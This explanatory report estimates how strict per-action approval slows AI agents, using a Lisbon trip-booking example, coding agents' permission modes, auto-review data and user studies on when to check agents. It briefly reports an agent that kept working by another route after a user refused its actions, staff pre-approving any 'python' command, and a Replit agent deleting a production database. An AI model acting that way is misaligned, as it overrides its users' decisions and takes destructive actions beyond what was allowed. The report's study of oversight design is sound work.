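# Which tasks become impractical when every AI agent action needs outside approval

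## What strict approval is and how its costs add up

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to take actions as well as produce text. It can run commands, edit files, fill in web forms, send messages and spend money, and a mistake in any of these can do harm before anyone notices. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database, which holds the live data behind a working product. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes the loss to an overly broad configuration that gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task.

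A simple safeguard is to let the agent only propose actions, which a person or a separate system must approve before they take effect. Partial versions are common. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent systems in production use as of April 2026, and 15 pause during a task to ask the user about at least some actions. The strict version requires approval for every action that changes anything. It gives the approver the most control but is also the slowest. The delay can range from a few seconds to several days, depending on the task and how closely the approver is watching.

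### An agent that books a trip

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon, three nights in a hotel and a restaurant table. The example is realistic, since OpenAI says its personal agents, called Dots, can make travel arrangements (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*).

A *side effect* is any change the agent makes outside its own working memory. Saving a ranking of six flights to a file, emailing the hotel and paying for a seat are all side effects, but ranking the flights in its reasoning is not. A *proposal* is a description of an intended side effect, such as "pay €212 for the 9:40 flight", that the agent submits instead of acting. The *approver* decides whether the proposal may run, and can be the traveller, a fixed rule such as "nothing above €300", or a second AI model. *Strict approval* is the rule that no side effect happens until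 an approver outside the agent has allowed it, so an agent that checks its own work and then goes ahead does not satisfy it.

*Selective approval* requires permission only for some actions, usually the costly or irreversible ones. An action is irreversible when nobody can undo its effects at acceptable cost, as with a non-refundable fare. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a compact rule of this kind: the agent should ask if the action is irreversible, if it costs more than a set spending limit, or if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which lets Dots shop, applies selective approval to purchases. As Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes it, the user reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase and then confirms with a check such as a fingerprint scan. (The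 Lisbon flight may need the traveller's own hands in any case, since United Airlines has said it will block agents from booking tickets.)

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents help researchers run large scientific computations. The agents can read logs and documentation freely and edit files within the user's own project, but riskier writes need confirmation. Submitting a computation always needs confirmation, even if the user has switched off the prompts for routine commands.

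*Plan approval* is a single approval that covers a whole list of intended actions. The traveller reads the itinerary with its prices and says yes once. This can satisfy strict approval if the list names every side effect and the agent keeps to it.

Finally, a *sandbox* is a closed computing environment in which an agent can act without affecting anything outside. A developer could build a mock travel site and let the agent make a thousand imaginary bookings there. Each booking is strictly still a side effect under the definition, but designers often exempt actions inside a sandbox because nothing outside depends on them. Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs sandboxed operations without asking and stops when one would reach outside the sandbox. A sandbox is of little help with booking the real hotel room, because the agent has to act outside it to do that.

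### How far the rule reaches

The definition of a side effect is harder to apply when an agent browses the web, because loading a page means sending a request to somebody else's computer. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding et al., 2022), the technical standard for such requests, classes an ordinary page load as "safe", or essentially read-only, because the sender neither requests nor expects any change on the server. The standard adds that changes happen anyway, since most servers log every request and following an advertisement will often charge an advertising account. It also warns that some content-editing sites put commands in their addresses, such as "page?do=delete", so a program that only follows links can delete things.

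Read literally, strict approval means the agent needs permission to look up a fare. Few people would want that, but exempting reading creates a risk, because a request can send private information out as well as bring public information in. If an agent reads the traveller's email and then loads a web address containing a passage from it, the agent has leaked the passage.

Developers have mostly required approval only much later in a task. OpenAI instructed Operator, an earlier agent that used a web browser, to ask for confirmation before the final step of any task with "external side effects", such as a purchase, a deletion or a message, but not before adding items to a cart, according to the instructions quoted in Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*. In the system card for a later version, OpenAI said it aimed to have the agent ask for confirmation before finalising actions that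 "affect the state of the world". Adding an item to a cart counts as an intermediate step under both wordings, although on a ticketing site it can keep a seat from other buyers for several minutes.

Software that sorts actions automatically needs a description of what each tool does. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, has labels for whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it reaches outside parties. Many tools have no labels, and by default a tool without labels counts as the worst case on every point. A program that honours the defaults therefore shows the same prompt for an unlabelled fare search as for a payment. An operator can also avoid the prompt by falsely marking a tool that deletes files as read-only, so the standard requires programs to treat labels from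 unknown sources as untrusted.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual structure built on such information. Software blocks actions covered by a "deny" rule, runs those covered by an "allow" rule, and sends the rest to a person. The number sent to a person depends on how well the software can classify actions by reversibility and potential damage, so two products with the same written approval policy can interrupt their users at very different rates.

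### Where the approver stands among the levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sorts agents into five levels by the user's role. An operator (level 1) does the planning and asks the agent for help. A collaborator (level 2) shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant (level 3) gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver (level 4) steps in only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot get past alone, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs a signature. An observer (level 5) can only watch the agent or switch it off.

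The essay's "approver" thus practises selective approval. Strict approval has no level of its own. It resembles level 1 in that the agent does not carry out the actions it suggests until the user approves them. But a level-1 user also decides what to do next, whereas an agent under strict approval may plan the entire Lisbon trip and need approval only to act on the plan. The essay allows for this combination because it treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Strict approval also differs from the essay's levels in who can approve. The essay's user is the person or AI system that made the request, while an approver can be a third party, such as the traveller's employer.

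### Four costs

Let n be the number of actions that need approval, and a the time the agent takes to carry out one action. Let w be the average *waiting time*, from the proposal to the moment the approver starts to look at it, and r the average *review time*, which the approver spends deciding. The most visible cost is delay:

added time = n × (w + r)

This holds when each action depends on the result of the previous one, so the agent can do nothing useful while it waits. If it can work on something else, the delay is shorter. Review often takes only seconds, but waiting time has no limit because the approver has usually gone away during a long task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that the agent pause, notify the person by email or chat, and resume after approval. This is sensible, but if the person is in a meeting, w may last until it ends.

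Some actions lose their value if they come late. If d is the time available, from the proposal to the last moment at which the action is still of use, then the action fails when

w + r > d

Suppose a hotel holds a room for 10 minutes and the traveller checks their phone every 15. If the request arrives at a random moment and takes 10 seconds to review, the approval will come too late about one time in three. An approval can also lapse after the approver gives it. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the payment token that follows a user's approval has a maximum amount and an expiry. If the fare rises above the maximum, or the agent reaches the payment page too late, the agent has to ask again, which adds another w + r.

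Other tasks have no sharp deadline but depend on trying many things. With a fixed time budget B and one action per attempt,

number of attempts = B / (a + w + r)

where an agent without approval would manage B / a. An agent that needs six seconds per attempt can make 4,800 attempts in an eight-hour day. A 10-second review of each cuts that to 1,800. With an approver who deals with one request every 15 minutes, the day allows 32. The same division works for a budget in money, with the price of an attempt and the approver's pay for reviewing it in place of the times.

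The approver's own labour is the remaining cost. Waiting takes none of it, but interruptions do, so the formula needs one more symbol, s, for the time the approver loses in leaving other work and returning to it:

labour = n × (r + s)

The review time is included both here and in the added time. A traveller who is also the approver should count it once, but a company that pays someone to approve has reason to count it twice, as delay and as wages.

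### Two hundred actions

Suppose the Lisbon trip takes 200 actions of six seconds each, counting every page load. Without approvals, the agent finishes in 20 minutes. If the traveller watches the screen and spends 10 seconds reviewing each proposed action, the job takes another 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. The total of 53 minutes is tedious but tolerable.

Now suppose the traveller is doing something else and checks in every 15 minutes, approving one request each time. The agent carries out the approved action in six seconds, proposes the next one and waits for the next check. Two hundred checks at 15-minute intervals take about 50 hours, or more than six working days if the traveller checks in only during an eight-hour working day. The total review time is still 33 minutes, and almost all the rest is waiting.

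This result holds only if the traveller leaves after each decision and each action depends on the one before. A traveller who stayed for ten requests in a row, which would take less than three minutes, would need 20 visits and about five hours. If all 200 actions were independent, the agent could submit them together and the traveller could review them all in one sitting.

A faster agent helps less when its actions need approval, because the waits stay the same. Halving the time per action shortens the unsupervised job from 20 minutes to 10 and the closely watched one from 53 to 43, but the 50-hour job still takes 50 hours.

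Reducing n does help, so the definition of a side effect affects how many hours approval takes. Suppose 150 of the 200 actions are page loads, 40 are form entries and other easily reversed changes, and 10 are payments, reservations and messages. For plan approval, assume the traveller needs 10 minutes to read the full list.

| What needs approval | Requests | Review time in total | Whole job, approver watching | Whole job, approver looks in every 15 minutes |
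|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, page loads included | 200 | 33 min | 53 min | about 50 h |
| Every action except page loads | 50 | 8 min | 28 min | about 12.5 h |
| Payments, reservations and messages | 10 | under 2 min | 22 min | about 2.5 h |
| One plan for the whole job | 1 | 10 min | 30 min | at most 45 min |

Plan approval does best by far for an absent approver, because the traveller's absence delays the job once instead of 200 times. The figure assumes that the plan won't need to change, but it may well have to. Wang and colleagues argue that users cannot specify in advance every permission an agent will need, since new sub-goals emerge during the work and outside conditions change. For example, a flight may sell out, so the hotel dates have to change too. If the agent returns four times with a revised plan, each revision takes two minutes to read, and each of the five requests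 waits seven and a half minutes on average, the job takes about an hour and a quarter, still far below 50 hours. A greater drawback than the added time is that a person who approves step 90 in advance doesn't know how step 89 will turn out.

The formulas also leave out what approval saves. A refusal at step 20 can save the agent 180 steps in the wrong direction. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found in an experiment with 48 people that confirmation partway through a task cut completion time by 13.54%. The formulas therefore overstate the net burden of approval, and come close to it only for an agent that seldom goes wrong.

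### When approval makes a task impractical

Slowness alone does not make a task impractical. PC Gamer reported that in 2025 an OpenAI research lead had an agent order cupcakes, which took it about an hour, and she still found this easier than placing the order herself. A trip that takes 50 hours to book is no problem if the traveller leaves in two months and the fares don't rise.

A task is *impractical* under an approval rule if either of two things happens: the deadline passes before the approved action can take effect, or delegating the task costs more than doing it oneself. With g for the time spent instructing and correcting the agent, and m for the time the person would need without it, the second condition, counted in the person's time, is

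g + n × (r + s) > m

Developers already weigh the effort of using an agent against that of doing the task themselves. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of these, 59% said they work without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% said they do so when further guidance and correction would take more effort than the task. Respondents reported their habits rather than measured times, and approval is only part of the effort they were describing. Still, their answers suggest that people stop delegating a task well before delegating it becomes impossible.

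For the Lisbon trip, suppose the traveller could book everything alone in 40 minutes. Watching the agent and approving all 200 actions takes 53 minutes of attention, because the six-second gaps between approvals are too short to do much else. Checking in every 15 minutes is worse if each interruption adds 30 seconds, because 200 interruptions then take more than two hours of the traveller's time. Both take longer than booking alone, so delegating is impractical even if the departure is months away. If only the ten payments, reservations and messages need approval, a traveller who checks in every 15 minutes spends under seven minutes on them, and delegating is worthwhile as long as instructing and correcting the agent takes less than about 33 minutes.

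## Coding agents that stop for permission

The Lisbon trip example used assumed numbers. For programming, companies and researchers have published data on what agents do, how long they work and how often people step in, so the burden of approval can be estimated from real use.

### What triggers a request

A coding agent works in a folder of project files. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, acts, checks the result and repeats if necessary. If a user asks it to fix failing tests (small programs that check whether the software behaves as intended), the agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, so the agent cannot submit all six for approval at the start.

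The settings determine which of these steps need permission. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before most file edits, shell commands (typed instructions that run programs) and network requests, but can read files without asking. The "accept edits" mode also lets it change files in the project folder and run simple file commands without asking, while other commands still need approval. Most users now start in a mode where a second model reviews actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

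OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate controls in Codex. The sandbox mode limits what the agent's commands can reach, and the approval policy determines when the agent has to ask. In the standard combination, the sandbox covers the project folder, and Codex works there without asking. It needs permission to edit files elsewhere or use the network, and it can also ask before using an outside app labelled as having side effects. Users can choose stricter settings. With a read-only sandbox, Codex asks before making edits or running commands. Under the "untrusted" policy, it edits freely but asks before running any command it does not recognise as safe.

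The table applies these rules to the failing tests, assuming one edit per attempt and tests that need no network.

| Setting | First test run | Searching and reading | Each edit | Each further test run | Requests for a fix that works first time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | asks | no request | asks | asks | 3 |
| Claude Code, accept edits | asks | no request | no request | asks | 2 |
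| Codex, read-only sandbox | asks | no request | asks | asks | 3 |
| Codex, "untrusted" policy | asks | no request | no request | asks | 2 |
| Codex, standard | no request | no request | no request | no request | 0 |

Manual mode is close to strict approval, except that reading needs no permission. Standard Codex uses selective approval, but unlike the mock travel site, its sandbox contains the real project folder. Edits there are side effects that may last, although they are usually easy to reverse. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before changing it so the user can restore it, but these copies can't undo a change to a remote database or a live website.

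### How often the requests come

In April 2026 OpenAI published a snapshot of its internal use of Codex in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went beyond it. Under manual approval, each of the 720 would have interrupted the user. OpenAI had a second model review them in the user's place, which left three for a person to settle. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and say the ratios depend on the use, the environment and how the sandbox is set up.

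If an agent asks for permission once every 14 actions on average, and the requests fall at random, a run of ten actions has a little under a 50% chance of finishing without a request. A run of 100 has less than a one in a thousand chance. Real requests probably cluster, for example while the agent is installing software, which improves the odds somewhat, but a long run would still be very unlikely to finish without stopping.

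Strict approval would produce many more requests, since the 9,280 sandboxed actions include edits and commands as well as reading. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough estimate, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had opted into publishing their logs. About 16% of the agents' two million actions created or edited files, and another 46% were shell commands. The combined 62% is too high for Manual mode, because many shell commands only list files or show a project's history. Excluding every file-handling and version-control command, even those that change things, lowers the share to about 40%. The agents took nearly nine actions per prompt on average, so a user in Manual mode would face three to five requests for each instruction.

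Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about coding agents' permission requests. One interviewee complained that answering them cancels out the time the agent saves: "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

An agent working in the background stops when it needs approval and nobody is there to give it. Trębacz and colleagues write that the default limits in OpenAI's Codex "often make long-running background sessions impossible". *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives the same reason for Anthropic's alternative, saying that with a request for every file write and shell command, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Both companies were promoting a replacement for manual approval, and OpenAI gives no count of sessions that failed. Still, the claim follows from how often an agent needs permission.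 If it needs permission once in 14 actions, it will complete about 13 before its first request, then stop if nobody is there.

Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had loosened the limits by telling Codex to run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. Python is a general-purpose language, so this rule approves in advance almost anything the agent can write in it.

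### How long people let an agent run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest study of how people supervise such agents. It draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build the model into their products. For Claude Code, the researchers measured *turns*, which begin when the agent starts work on a prompt and end when it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

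The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Because the increase was smooth across model releases, Anthropic infers that better models were only part of the cause. Growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements may also have contributed.

Other data show the same pattern of many short turns and a few very long ones. Baumann and colleagues found that the median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from the research newsletter of the analytics company Jellyfish, reports a median of one minute, the shortest time its method can record, and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes.

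Manual approval works reasonably well for the short turns. Three to five requests at ten seconds each would roughly double a 45-second turn, which is irritating but bearable. The long turns are harder to interpret because Anthropic's figures combine sessions with and without manual approval. Jellyfishresearch found that people were active for 30% of the time or less in 83% of the longest turns, but in only 9% of turns below the 90th percentile. Part of that difference comes from the method. It ends a turn whenever the user steps in, so a turn can only become long if the user mostly stays away.

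A long turn may also contain few actions. One agent in the Jellyfish data ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. A single approval could have started that process, but someone would have had to give a second approval before the agent could act on the result.

Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions use full automatic approval in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Over the same range, the share of turns that users interrupt rises from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

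That reading is plausible, but other explanations also fit the data. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the change may come from people finding a setting they had already wanted. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as the study acknowledges. The curve covers only people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was an exceptionally heavy user and may never have resembled the typical newcomer. Even in this group, fewer than half of sessions ran on full automatic approval.

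An interruption is also a weaker control than an approval, because it comes after the agent has started to act. It works well for a bad edit, which the user can reverse, but badly for a deleted database.

### Why people are less involved in complex tasks

On the public API, the study found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). Involvement is a broader category than approval. A model classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats both figures as upper bounds.

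Anthropic offers two explanations for the gap. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give the agent more freedom anyway.

The first explanation fits what users say they want. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70% said they oversee an agent more closely when the work is important or risky, and some interviewees said they review complex tasks more carefully. If people could supervise as they wished, we would expect them to be more involved in harder tasks. Claude Code users do interrupt more often on complex tasks, so they have not lost interest. One interviewee said there were too many permission requests to go through.

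The rise in automatic approval with experience roughly limits how much of the gap between 87% and 67% the second explanation can account for. That rise is also about 20 percentage points, so if API users behave like Claude Code users, experience could explain the whole gap only if newcomers did all the simple tasks and veterans did all the complex ones. If veterans instead did 40% of the simple tasks and 70% of the complex ones, experience would explain about six of the 20 points. The true share could be higher, because the rise is measured in sessions and the gap in single actions, and automatically approved sessions may contain more actions than others.

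Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. A typical novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12, a difference of 140%. After the researchers adjusted for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions, compounding to about 41% over four steps. So expertise matters by itself, but much of the raw difference is associated with the other factors, including the tasks that experts take on.

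This supports the second explanation only indirectly, because expertise at a task differs from experience with Claude Code, and actions per prompt do not measure approval. Some API traffic comes from automated systems with no user present, and a third possible explanation is that these systems handle more of the complex work. The number of steps probably explains more of the gap than experience does. Comparing simple and complex tasks done by equally experienced people would settle the question, but Anthropic cannot measure experience on its API.

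### Approving a plan and approving a command

In the study of 400,000 sessions, users made on average about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into these two categories.

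When an agent asks permission to run a command, the user has to make the kind of decision they mostly leave to the agent. They may not know why the command is needed or what else it could do. Trębacz and colleagues list approval without full understanding among the risks of frequent prompts. A plan, by contrast, covers what to build and how, which most users already have views on.

Refusing a plan also has a clearer meaning than refusing a single action, because it can rule out the whole approach. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, Codex stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee had turned down particular actions and could not tell whether the new route respected the reason for refusing.

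Claude Code has a plan mode in which the agent explores the project and writes a proposal, but normally cannot edit the source files until the user accepts it. The user can then let the agent continue under automatic review, check each edit by hand, or send it back to keep planning. People seem to use this moment to step in. Baumann and colleagues found that presenting a finished plan made up 0.1% of all actions but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. It is a convenient place to object because the agent pauses there anyway and no code has changed yet.

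Plan approval works poorly in programming because a plan seldom lists the side effects. "Make the login page retry after a failed connection" could mean two edits or 20, plus the commands needed to test them. When an agent is fixing a bug, its next edit depends on the next error message, so under strict approval it must still request permission for each edit and command, which the plan was supposed to avoid.

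### Which coding tasks survive

Short coding tasks remain practical under manual approval if the user stays nearby and would need longer to do the work alone than to review the requests. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends directing the agent turn by turn for shorter tasks, such as adding a like button, where the agent reads the code, makes the edit and runs the tests. In Manual mode, that could take as few as two requests, or 20 seconds of review at the 10 seconds per request assumed for the Lisbon trip. A one-off repair that takes three attempts needs seven requests, or a little over a minute of review.

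Putting finished code on a live website can also remain practical when every action needs approval. It may take only a few commands, and a mistake can reach customers before anyone undoes it, so a minute's delay matters little by comparison. Many practitioners are similarly cautious about powerful commands. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56% of those who answered the permission questions would never grant an agent administrator rights, and 22% refuse to give blanket permission and prefer a request each time.

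Long test-and-repair loops fare much worse. Suppose a fault takes 50 attempts to fix and the tests run for two minutes each time. Without approval the agent needs about an hour and three-quarters, nearly all of it spent running tests. Manual mode adds 101 requests, which take only 17 more minutes if the approver never leaves the screen. But that person has to approve an edit and the next test run about every two minutes for two hours. If they try to do other work between requests and lose 30 seconds each time they switch back, the job takes about 42 minutes of their attention. Anyone who could find the fault alone in 40 minutes would do better without the agent. If the approver looked in only every 15 minutes and answered both requests at each visit, the job would take about 13 hours.

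The loop becomes practical again if fixed rules make the repetitive decisions. Claude Code lets users allow a particular command, such as the one that runs the tests, which halves the requests. Accept-edits mode removes most of the remaining requests. This can still count as strict approval, with a fixed rule as the approver, but the person gives up more control than it first appears. Running the tests also runs the project's code, including what the agent has just written. With both rules in place, new code runs before anyone has read it, and only a sandbox limits what it can do.

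Unattended runs don't work unless something other than a person can approve actions. When another program starts Claude Code without setting a permission mode, recent versions use Manual mode and deny any action that needs approval, unless a rule or another piece of software grants it. In an ordinary session, the agent waits for an answer. If each action takes six seconds and one in 14 needs approval, an agent that starts at 11 p.m. would typically reach its first request before 11:02 and then wait until someone answered in the morning.

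## Web errands and office chores: how often a user should be asked

A coding agent can run tests to check its work. An agent that books hotels or files expenses usually has no similar check, and often only the user can tell that it picked the wrong dates. Asking the user can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it, which mostly saves time, and can prevent an action that nobody could undo. The best moments to ask are different for catching mistakes and for preventing irreversible actions.

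### How people look for an agent's mistakes

Jieyu Zhou and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology began *When Should Users Check?* by watching eight people supervise agents on five tasks: planning travel, filling an online cart with pizza ingredients, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. The agents were Manus, Browser Use and ChatGPT agent (no longer available, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page). The participants checked every step of the first task but only the final result of the other four.

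Seven of the eight participants disliked waiting until the end. One complained that the agent had wasted its time on something far from the original request. But participants didn't want to check everything either, and another said that if they had to, "I'd rather do it myself".

When a result looked wrong, most participants went through the same four stages. They compared the final screen with what they had asked for (confirmation), read the history from the beginning to find the first wrong step (diagnosis), told the agent how to fix it (correction), and waited while it repeated the work from that point (redo). Of 40 trials, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction. In five trials the participant missed an error. Two of these were hotel bookings where it was unclear what counted as an error, for example when the agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport.

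Approval rules are poorly suited to catching the most frequent error, in which the agent's log recorded one action but the screen showed another. In one case, the log entry was "click July 4th" but the calendar showed July 9. A user asked to approve that click in advance would have seen a correct proposal and approved it.

### The cost of a check, term by term

Zhou and colleagues turned the four stages into a formula for the user's expected time. Suppose a task has N steps and the user has verified everything up to step i. The agent continues to step j and then stops for a check. Let C be the time the check takes, D the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, F the time to explain a correction, and R the time the agent needs to redo one step. V(i) is the expected time still to come once step i is verified, if all later checks happen at the best moments. With the next check after step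 j, the expected time is

T(i, j) = C + P × V(j) + Σ Q(k) × [(k − i) × D + F + (j − k + 1) × R + V(k − 1)]

where the sum covers every step k from i + 1 to j.

- C appears on its own because the user spends this time whatever the check reveals.
- P is the chance that all the steps since the last check are right, which is the product of their success probabilities. In that case only V(j) remains.
- Q(k) is the chance that step k is the first wrong one.
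- The bracket is the price of that mistake. The user inspects k − i steps to find it, explains the correction, and waits while the agent redoes everything from step k to step j. The steps before k now count as verified, so V(k − 1) remains.

V(i) is the smallest T(i, j) over all possible next checks, and V(N) is zero, so a program can find the best schedule by working backwards from the last step. The formula leaves out the agent's first pass through the steps, which takes equally long under any schedule. Zhou and colleagues also drop F when they compare schedules, because the user has to explain each correction no matter when the mistake is found.

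The formula assumes that one wrong step makes every later step wrong until somebody corrects it, so the later an error is found, the more work has to be redone. This assumption fits an agent that has searched for the wrong dates, but not one that has put the wrong brand of cheese in a cart and then added the right tomatoes.

### A five-step example

The paper works through a five-step task whose steps have success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. C, D and R each equal one unit.

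When every step is checked, a step that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average. Each attempt requires one check, and each of the 1/p − 1 failures also requires one diagnosis and one redo, so the step takes 3/p − 2 units on average. That is 2.29 units for each of the first two steps, 1.33 for the third and 1.53 for each of the last two, or 8.96 in total.

For the best schedule, working backwards gives these values:

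| Last step known to be right | Best moment for the next check | Expected units still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | after step 5 | 1.53 |
| 3 | after step 5 | 2.39 |
| 2 | after step 5 | 3.22 |
| 1 | after step 3 | 5.48 |
| none | after step 2 | 7.51 |

The last row shows how the terms combine. The check after step 2 costs 1. There is a 0.49 chance that both steps are right, which leaves 3.22. There is a 0.3 chance that step 1 is wrong, which costs one diagnosis and two redos and puts the user back at the start, and a 0.21 chance that only step 2 is wrong, which costs two diagnoses and one redo and leaves 5.48. So

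V(0) = 1 + 0.49 × 3.22 + 0.3 × (3 + V(0)) + 0.21 × (3 + 5.48)

and V(0) comes to 7.51. If nothing goes wrong, the user checks twice, after steps 2 and 5.

Zhou and colleagues describe a denser schedule for this example, with checks after steps 2, 3 and 5 once step 1 is verified. If the user also checks step 1, this schedule totals 8.29 units under the formula, which is less than checking every step but not the minimum. A single check at the end totals 9.68. With an agent this unreliable, checking every step totals only 19% more than the best schedule, and less than checking once at the end.

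The comparison changes when the agent improves. The next table repeats the calculation with a success rate of 0.99 per step. It also applies the formula to a 16-step image-editing task from the paper's simulations, in which a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 seconds, and redoing a step takes 10 seconds.

| Task | Success rate per step | Check every step | Check only at the end | Best schedule |
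|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps | 0.7 to 0.9 | 8.96 units | 9.68 units | 7.51 units |
| Five steps | 0.99 | 5.15 units | 1.35 units | 1.35 units |
| Image editing, 16 steps | 0.91 | 196 seconds | 187 seconds | 104 seconds |
| Image editing, 16 steps | 0.99 | 164 seconds | 29 seconds | 29 seconds |

At a success rate of 0.99, checking every step is nearly four times as burdensome as the best schedule for the short task, and more than five times as burdensome for the image task. Better agents reduce the burden of every schedule, but someone who checks all 16 steps still makes 16 checks even if the agent never errs, while the best schedule shrinks towards a single check. In the paper's own simulation of the image task, the best schedule checks nearly every step when the success rate is 0.7 or lower. The number of checks falls quickly above 0.8, and only one is left at 0.99.

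These times also assume that the user is present. If the user is away, C must include the waiting time from the basic delay formula, which makes the best interval between checks longer.

### What the 48-person experiment compared

Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedule on 48 people, using a simulated agent so that its speed and mistakes would be the same for everyone. Each participant supervised an eight-step shopping task, a 12-step image edit and a 16-step Overcooked task, once with checks at the times set by the formula and once with a single check at the end. The two versions of each task had different content, but the error came at the same point in both.

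The intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. Most of the saving came from tasks with early mistakes, where the time fell by about 29%. The time fell by about 2% when the mistake was in the middle and rose by 4.5% when it was late. Each check was also 38% shorter on average, because participants only had to think about the latest steps.

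The experiment found that a few well-placed checks beat one late check. Nobody in it checked every step, so it does not measure strict approval, and a person who preferred a few checks could still find 16 unbearable. The closest test of constant checking is another of the paper's simulations, which placed checks at random and varied their number from about one to one at every step. In all three tasks, completion time followed a U shape, because the agent had to redo a lot of work when there were few checks and the user spent too long confirming when there were many.

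The 13.54% probably also overstates the saving in ordinary use, because every trial in the comparison contained a mistake. Participants each did one error-free trial, but the comparison left it out. At the success rates that Zhou and colleagues assumed (between 87.5% and 93% per step), about a third of runs would have no mistakes, and extra checks would only add time to those runs. The rates came from trial runs with 2025 agents, and more reliable agents would have even more error-free runs.

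### Why an irreversible action needs a different rule

In this model, a check comes after the agent has acted, whereas under strict approval the user decides beforehand. The order hardly matters for an item in a shopping cart, since the agent can take it out again. But the agent can't undo a sent email or a non-refundable booking, so R has no meaningful value and a check one step later comes too late. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that future versions include compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

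As agents become more reliable, checking cart items stops being worthwhile long before approving hotel bookings does. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent's next action is wrong, and that the user would notice the mistake in a 10-second review. Redoing a step in the shopping task took 20 seconds, so the expected loss from a wrong item is a fifth of a second, and the review is a waste of time. For a non-refundable €300 hotel booking, the expected loss is €3. Ten seconds are worth about 8 cents to a traveller who values their time at €30 an hour, so approval is worthwhile until the agent gets fewer than one booking in 3,600 wrong.

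*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a rule that makes this kind of comparison for every action. Software estimates how likely the action is to fail and how much harm a failure would do. It then runs the action directly, verifies it automatically, tries it in a sandbox or asks a person, whichever has the lowest total of expected harm and cost. Each simulated task had 20 actions. Overall, 58% of actions only read information, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible.

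| Rule | Tasks with a seriously harmful error | Tasks with no error at all | Computing cost per action | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 29.5% | 0 | 0% |
| Verify every action | 15.5% | 58.8% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Verify only actions that change something | 15.5% | 43.8% | 0.42 | 0% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 47.0% | 0.49 | 8.7% |
| Strongest available check on the most consequential actions | 4.4% | 43.5% | 0.49 | 13.8% |

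Verifying the reading steps more than doubled the cost and did not reduce serious harm, although it helped the agent finish more tasks without error. Serious harm did not fall largely because Zhang and colleagues gave reading steps consequences that were mostly too small to count as serious. Their simulation would miss leaks of private data that can happen when an agent loads a web address.

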